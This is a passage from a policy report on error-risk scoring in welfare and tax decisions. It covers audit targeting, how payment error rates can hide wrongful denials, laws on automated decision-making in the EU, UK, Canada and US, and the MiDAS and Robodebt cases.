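Changing what the model predicted reversed the disparity. About a third of the returns with the highest predicted overclaims listed a child or other dependent whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, compared with 4 percent of the returns with the highest predicted underreporting of any kind. This error was more common among Black claimants than among other claimants (27 percent of returns against 16 percent), perhaps partly because the rules can stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. A model that predicts unpaid tax of any kind mostly selects business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit,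 and few of the largest underreporters were Black.

The IRS has a practical reason for its choice. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so switching to the broader model would make the average audit about ten times as expensive. At those costs, audits selected by the model that targets credits find about $180 of underreporting per dollar spent, compared with about $29 for the broader model. The true gap is probably smaller, because a $23 audit by mail would miss some of what the random audits found. The researchers question whether the IRS should choose based on cost, because an agency that avoids expensive audits may avoid the people most likely to contest an audit.

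These audits also burden the taxpayer, unlike a reread of the file. The IRS does 94 percent of its EITC audits by mail and holds the refund during about two-thirds of them. If the taxpayer doesn't answer in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim. A parent who is entitled to the credit but misses the letter can therefore lose it, and her claim may be recorded as an error.

SNAP agencies face a similar choice about which errors to predict. A model trained only on overpayments will flag different families for review than one trained on both overpayments and underpayments, so a state should compare who gets reviewed under each before choosing.

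In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration's risk model directly used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. The risk ratings of applications led officials to treat many parents as fraudsters and demand large sums back, sometimes over small mistakes.

### Errors that the payment error rate leaves out

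Scoring draft awards can't identify families whom a state wrongly turns away, and the payment error rate (PER) doesn't count them either. A state can therefore lower its PER by making benefits harder to get, without making its awards more accurate.

Suppose 1,000 households each receive $300 a month. Payment errors total $18,000 for the 200 households with irregular pay and $11,000 for the other 800, so the PER is $29,000 ÷ $300,000, or 9.7 percent. The state then demands extra proof of income, and half of the households with irregular pay lose their benefits because they can't supply it, although all of them are eligible. If their errors were typical of the group, the remaining errors total $20,000 out of $270,000, and the PER falls to 7.4 percent. Under the new cost share, the state would pay 5 percent of its benefit costs instead of 10. But eligible families lose about $30,000 a month,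 more than the total payment errors before the change.

Arizona may be doing something like this on a large scale. The number of people receiving SNAP in the state has halved, and about 200,000 of the nearly 500,000 people who no longer receive benefits are children, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions* (2026). Officials were anxious to avoid the cost share, so they began requiring more information from applicants after the state had laid off staff. One mother of four said it took her eight months to get her benefits back. Katie Bergh of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the cuts, said applicants waited months while the state kept asking for more documents.

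Some of those who left no longer qualified. The 2025 law extended work requirements to adults up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. It also removed exemptions for veterans and homeless people and narrowed eligibility for noncitizens. Federal officials praised Arizona for directing benefits to the right people, and a White House spokesperson called the cost share a reasonable way to crack down on waste, fraud and abuse. The state says its caseload is stabilising, and its new budget includes money to speed up decisions.

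The new eligibility rules apply nationwide, though, and national enrolment fell by only about 12 percent in the year to March 2026. Arizona may have applied the rules sooner than other states, as some officials there suggest, but the difference is large enough that many eligible people probably lost benefits. Nobody has published a count of them. The reported cause is a general demand for documents, with no mention of a risk score. If a state demanded documents only from households with high scores, eligible people in that smaller group could lose benefits in the same way, and the losses would be harder to notice.

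The separate error rate for denied and closed cases is only a partial check, because states face no penalty for wrongful denials. The Better Government Lab points out that a proposed rule change would have addressed this. A reviewer reading the file may also find that the state correctly closed a case for a missing document, even though the family was eligible.

### How to find the missing errors

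An agency can score its refusals as well as its awards. It needs a separate model for refusals because the warning signs are different. These include a missed interview, a letter returned by the post office, or an unconfirmed data match. If the agency audits 100 random refusals a month and 8 percent are wrong, it will have about 96 examples of wrong refusals after a year. That is enough to fit a simple model, which the agency can use to send the riskiest refusals to a person before they take effect.

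It should also publish results by group. The share of each group that staff review says little by itself, since a group with more errors should get more reviews. More useful figures are:

- the share of correct awards that staff reviewed
- the share of wrong awards that they missed, estimated from random audits
- the average delay that a review caused
- the share of reviewed households that lost benefits over a missing document
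- the money that reviews restored to underpaid households

The groups should include local offices. Most states with a tool let local agencies customise it, and Thorn and colleagues warn that this can make payments more accurate in some parts of a state than in others. A state can do some of the checks for bias before launch. The Better Government Lab used California's QC records to check hypothetical rules for bias, such as one that flags households that have earnings and whose shelter costs are high for their income. Because the public records leave out ineligible households and denials, a state should repeat the test with its full records.

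People who drop out are the hardest to count because many of them never receive a decision on whether they were eligible, so the agency has to find them. Suppose it closes 5,000 cases in a year over missing documents or interviews, draws 200 at random, reaches 150 of those households and establishes that 60 were eligible. If none of the 50 it couldn't reach were eligible, the share is 30 percent, or 1,500 households. If all of them were, it is 55 percent, or 2,750. The range is wide even before allowing for sampling error, but more phone calls and home visits would narrow it. Even at the lower figure, the agency would know that at least part of any fall in its error rate came from turning away people who were eligible for food aid.

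## What does the law require?

Whether an agency may issue a decision automatically depends mostly on how much the decision can affect the person, and very little on how likely it is to be wrong. An agency with a calibrated score therefore might not be allowed to automate every decision with a low risk of error and save its staff for the rest.

### May a low-risk decision pass with no person involved?

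Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), restricts fully automated decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Granting or refusing a benefit has legal effects, so the article applies to a fully automated benefit decision even if the chance of error is only 1 percent.

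Article 22 makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions authorised by EU or national law. A benefits agency will normally need the last of these. For decisions based on consent or a contract, the article guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the result. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", so a benefit claimant's protection depends largely on her country's legislation.

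German tax law is an example of such authorisation and closely resembles the routing policy described earlier. Since 2017 the Fiscal Code has let tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The offices may use a risk management system to pick returns for examination, but they must also pick enough returns at random for a full check. Officials must examine the returns that the system flags, be able to choose others themselves, and regularly test whether the system works. A taxpayer, whatever her risk, can also have an official handle her return by writing in a designated field.

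Britain loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An agency may now let a computer make most significant decisions alone if it tells the people affected about them and lets them make representations, reach a human and contest the outcome.

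Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records. A computer may make these decisions on its own only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority for the decision. A British agency will therefore find it harder to automate a disability award than a payment that depends only on rent and income.

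Canada classifies whole systems by the harm they could do. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, a system may decide without direct human involvement at impact levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but human involvement still increases with the impact level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026.

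Departments determine the level with a questionnaire worth up to 169 risk points. A benefits system that scores 90 points, or 53 percent, is at level III, which starts at 51 percent. If the department also earns at least 80 percent of the points available for safeguards, it deducts 15 percent from the system's risk score, which falls to 76.5 points, or 45 percent. The system is then at level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision, although a wrong refusal would harm a family just as much as before. The calculation does not use the risk scores of individual decisions.

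US law gives people no general right to a human decision. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), explains that federal agencies using such AI must adopt minimum risk management practices or seek a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind the states that run SNAP, but federal SNAP law requires that public employees hired under merit rules certify households, which leaves little room for fully automated awards.

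### Can the score itself be a regulated decision?

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA (case C-634/21), holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a calculation that the lender had never seen.

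An error-risk score usually has a much weaker effect, because a high score leads only to a second reading. But an agency can't escape the ruling just by saying that its score rates decisions and not people, because the model still uses the household's earnings, size and history. What happens after the score is calculated probably matters more:

| What the agency does | Does the SCHUFA reasoning reach the score? |
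|---|---|
| A worker drafts the award, and a high score sends it to a supervisor for a quick reread | Probably not, since the score settles nothing |
| A high score holds up a family's food benefit for weeks | Possibly, since the delay itself may affect the family significantly |
| A high score leads to a refusal unless the household proves its case, and reviewers nearly always go along | Probably, since the score in effect decides |
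| Software drafts the award, and a low score lets it go out unread | The award is an automated decision anyway, whatever the status of the score |

These answers are inferred from a case about loans, and court judgments on scores that only set the order of review are hard to find. An agency can at least check whether its practice now fits the third row. If auditors find that 30 percent of flagged awards are wrong but reviewers cut or refuse 90 percent of them, the reviewers are following the score.

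Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that shows an officer a score or sorts applications by machine-defined criteria, even if the officer makes the final decision. It also covers rules that staff wrote from experience if those rules replace or assist judgement. A Canadian department using Rhode Island's six-feature rule would have to comply, while one that only checked forms for empty fields would not. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, so the directive doesn't cover scores for federal tax assessments.

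The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has proposed a similarly broad reading of "decision". Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision would include any conclusion that may influence later actions, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* (2026). But the new safeguards apply only to significant decisions, and a quick reread of a file would rarely be significant.

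### What must review and accuracy amount to?

Under the new UK articles, a decision is fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The articles set no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Their only guidance is that an agency must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the term "meaningful involvement" inconsistently. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) says a statutory code of practice is expected later in 2026.

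The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The act exempts some supporting tools, such as one that improves the result of work a person has already completed, and this could cover a score that checks a worker's draft. But the exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, and a model that predicts errors from a household's circumstances may well count as profiling, so it would be risky for an agency to assume its score is exempt.

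| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it | How many errors the overseers must catch |
| 15, accuracy | The system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and the supplier must declare its accuracy measures in the instructions | Which measures to use, and how good is good enough |
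| 26, duties of the user | The agency must assign trained and competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months | How many minutes they get for each case |

These duties were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for benefits systems and other uses on the same list.

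A supplier could meet Article 15 by declaring how well its score ranks decisions, even if the probabilities were twice as high as they should be. An agency that uses the score to set a threshold therefore has to require calibration in its contract. Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias as a danger, but it has a bigger gap. It requires only that reviewers be able to resist the bias, and nobody has to test whether they do. Evidence from child welfare suggests that whether reviewers resist it varies a great deal with the task and the design of the review.

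### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to issue fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. It compared claims with employers' records. If they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could automatically find her guilty of fraud if she didn't answer in time. Some notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking.

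More than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay the debts MiDAS assigned to them, Michigan Public reports. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

The agency had two kinds of warning, mismatches and successful appeals. Each mismatch was a failed validation check that should have started an inquiry. The agency instead treated a claimant's failure to reply as an admission, although an unanswered letter is evidence only that nobody answered it. A successful appeal corrected that claimant's case but didn't change the procedure, and people who never saw the notice didn't appeal.

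Adding staff would not have been enough. When the agency finished reviewing its old fraud findings in 2017, it reported that 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but human review is not meaningful when 44 percent of the resulting fraud findings are wrong.

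A calibrated trigger could have exposed this quickly. With an error rate of 85 percent, a random audit of 20 findings would have found about 17 errors. A score based on such audits would have sent nearly every finding to a person. A score trained on the agency's own records would have been useless, because the agency recorded unanswered questionnaires as proven fraud. No score could have supplied the missing evidence of intent. The right remedy was a mandatory trigger for every fraud finding and a rule that staff may not find fraud without evidence of it.

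The current laws would have helped Michigan's claimants to different degrees. The UK articles would have given them a right to reach a person, but this would have done little for those who never got the letter. Canada's directive would have required a person to make the final decision if the system had been at level III or IV. That requirement would not have been enough, because Michigan staff were involved in thousands of wrong findings.

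### Robodebt and a rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student worked full time for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and then received benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits, even though she reported her income truthfully. If she couldn't produce old payslips, the government could use the averages to calculate a debt.

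The law required benefits to depend on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging income had not given it a proper basis for one woman's debt. A judge later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a lawful basis, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that in 2014, before the scheme began, officials had received internal legal advice against averaging. In early 2017 the department acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who got its first letters owed nothing once they had explained their circumstances. That figure covered only people who responded, so it showed little about the rest. From 2017, tribunal members set debts aside because averages didn't prove them. The government didn't change its practice, and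 it didn't appeal those rulings to a level where they would have been published. In 2018 outside lawyers advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left that advice in draft.

A calibrated score could have found many of the wrong amounts. Averaging gives about the right amount for someone with steady pay but can be badly wrong for someone with irregular work, so a model trained on audits that used real payslips would have given the student's debt a high score. It would have given a low score to the debt of a person with steady pay, and the department would have issued that debt without review. The debt would still have been unlawful, because the average was no more proof of her earnings than of the student's. A good score might even have kept the scheme going longer by removing its most obvious mistakes. If the auditors had also accepted averages as proof, they would have marked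 nearly every debt as correct, and the scores would have been low and perfectly calibrated to those audits.

An agency therefore needs a different trigger for acting on legal errors. One wrong debt in a sample of 100 may be due to chance, but one well-reasoned ruling that the method is unlawful can invalidate every debt that depends on it. After such a ruling, the agency should stop issuing similar debts until it wins an appeal or changes the method. Canada's directive sensibly requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, but Australian officials had legal advice and went ahead anyway. Publishing the advice or the tribunal rulings would have made it harder for them to proceed.

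Australia has been slow to change its law. The Royal Commission recommended a body to audit automated decisions and a legal framework with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The government consulted on such a framework from late 2024, but there is little sign that it has become law. A narrower privacy reform, which takes effect on December 10, 2026, requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decision that computers make or help to make. A welfare recipient could learn from such a policy that a computer calculates debts, but not the reasons for her own debt. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes the reform as less strict than the GDPR.

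### Should everyone have a right to a person?

Both scandals led to calls for stronger rights against automated decisions. Martin, Surani and colleagues argue in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024) that blanket rights are a mistake. They were responding to a 2023 White House draft policy. Whenever AI meaningfully influenced a benefit decision, the draft would have required impact assessments, public consultation and, where practicable, a chance to opt out. M-25-21 has since replaced the policy that came out of that draft, but the argument applies to any law that imposes the same duties on all uses of AI.

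Martin and colleagues rank nine uses of AI in unemployment insurance from least to most likely to influence the outcome. Checking draft decisions for errors is fourth, flagging claims as suspected fraud is seventh, and deciding claims automatically is ninth. They argue that if all nine carried the same duties, agencies would give up harmless tools that could speed up payments. And if many people opted out of even a check for blank fields, the agency would have to run two systems, and everybody would wait longer.

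In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about ending disability benefits, the US Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision together with the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. An error-risk score seems well suited to this test because it estimates the risk of a wrong decision.

The argument is also persuasive about the harm of doing nothing. States paid 97 percent of first unemployment benefits on time before the pandemic but less than 60 percent when claims surged. Martin and colleagues add that nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice. That figure includes correct denials with defective notices, so it doesn't mean that half of the families were eligible, but it does show that human decisions are a poor baseline.

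The best case for a right to a human decision that doesn't depend on a risk score is that, if the score determines how much process people get, the agency that made the rule also decides how dangerous the rule is. Michigan's agency and the Australian government both judged this badly, and the Australian government had been warned. A person who can demand a human decision doesn't have to rely on the agency to measure its errors honestly. She also knows things the agency doesn't, such as that her job ended in March, which a score calculated from old data can't take into account.

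Another argument rests on dignity. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes Article 22 as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, if the state refuses someone food or accuses them of fraud, it owes them an answer from a person, even if the computer was right.

These arguments support a right to reach a person on request, which takes far less staff time than having a person make every decision. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and 2 percent of people ask, it needs 200 extra reviews, so the objection about running two systems is weak here. A more serious problem is that people use such rights unevenly, and the wrongly accused Australians and Michiganders already had rights of appeal. Agencies should therefore offer the right to everyone seriously affected by a decision,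 and keep using scores and random audits to find errors for people who don't ask, a combination German taxpayers already have.

Risk should still determine how much process a tool needs before anyone contests a decision. It makes sense to require public consultation for a system that refuses claims but not for one that finds misread pay stubs. That part of Martin and colleagues' argument still holds, as does their proposal that staff regularly check a random sample of AI outputs.

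### What a person needs to contest a decision

People can't effectively contest a decision if nobody can reconstruct how the agency reached it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this. A SNAP household normally has 90 days to ask for a hearing, and a state may owe it up to 12 months of underpaid benefits, so an agency that kept logs for only six months could have deleted half of the relevant records. Agencies should keep logs at least until every deadline for appeal and repayment has passed.

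| What to log | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Each fact used, with its source and date | Whether the wage figure came from a job that had ended |
| The result of every check, including those that couldn't run | Whether the agency ignored a warning |
| The draft, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and rules | Whether the case should have gone to a person |
| What the reviewer opened, what she changed and why | Whether anybody really reviewed it |
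| The notices sent, and any that came back | Whether the person had a chance to answer |
| Complaints, overrides and reversals, with the reasons | Whether the same fault affects other people |

The last row would have mattered most in Michigan and Australia. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. An agency that buys its score also needs access to the supplier's software. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to test proprietary systems, or let outsiders test them, for an audit, an investigation or a court case. States buying commercial scores should insist on the same terms.

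Most of the log doesn't have to go to the household. *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR* (2022) says the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about another credit score (C-203/22) that the explanation must make clear which data the organisation used and how, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the organisation claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the two sides' interests.

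Agencies have a better reason for secrecy when applicants could use the details to avoid checks. German law forbids tax offices to publish details of their risk management systems if that would endanger fair and lawful taxation. The risk of avoidance is a reason not to publish the review threshold, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell a family which discrepancy reduced its benefit.

Canada's directive requires an explanation with each refusal at the higher impact levels, along with the ways to challenge it. A notice should also state whether a person reviewed the decision. The family of four in the earlier example could act on a notice that the state had counted $1,900 a month in wages instead of the $1,400 the family reported, that the extra $500 came from a named employer's report for January to March, and that the benefit would be $120 higher without it. Telling them "your case was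 rated high risk" or giving them a score of 41 percent would not help. In case the job ended in March, the notice should also include a number to call, a deadline, and the name of an office where someone has the authority to change the decision.
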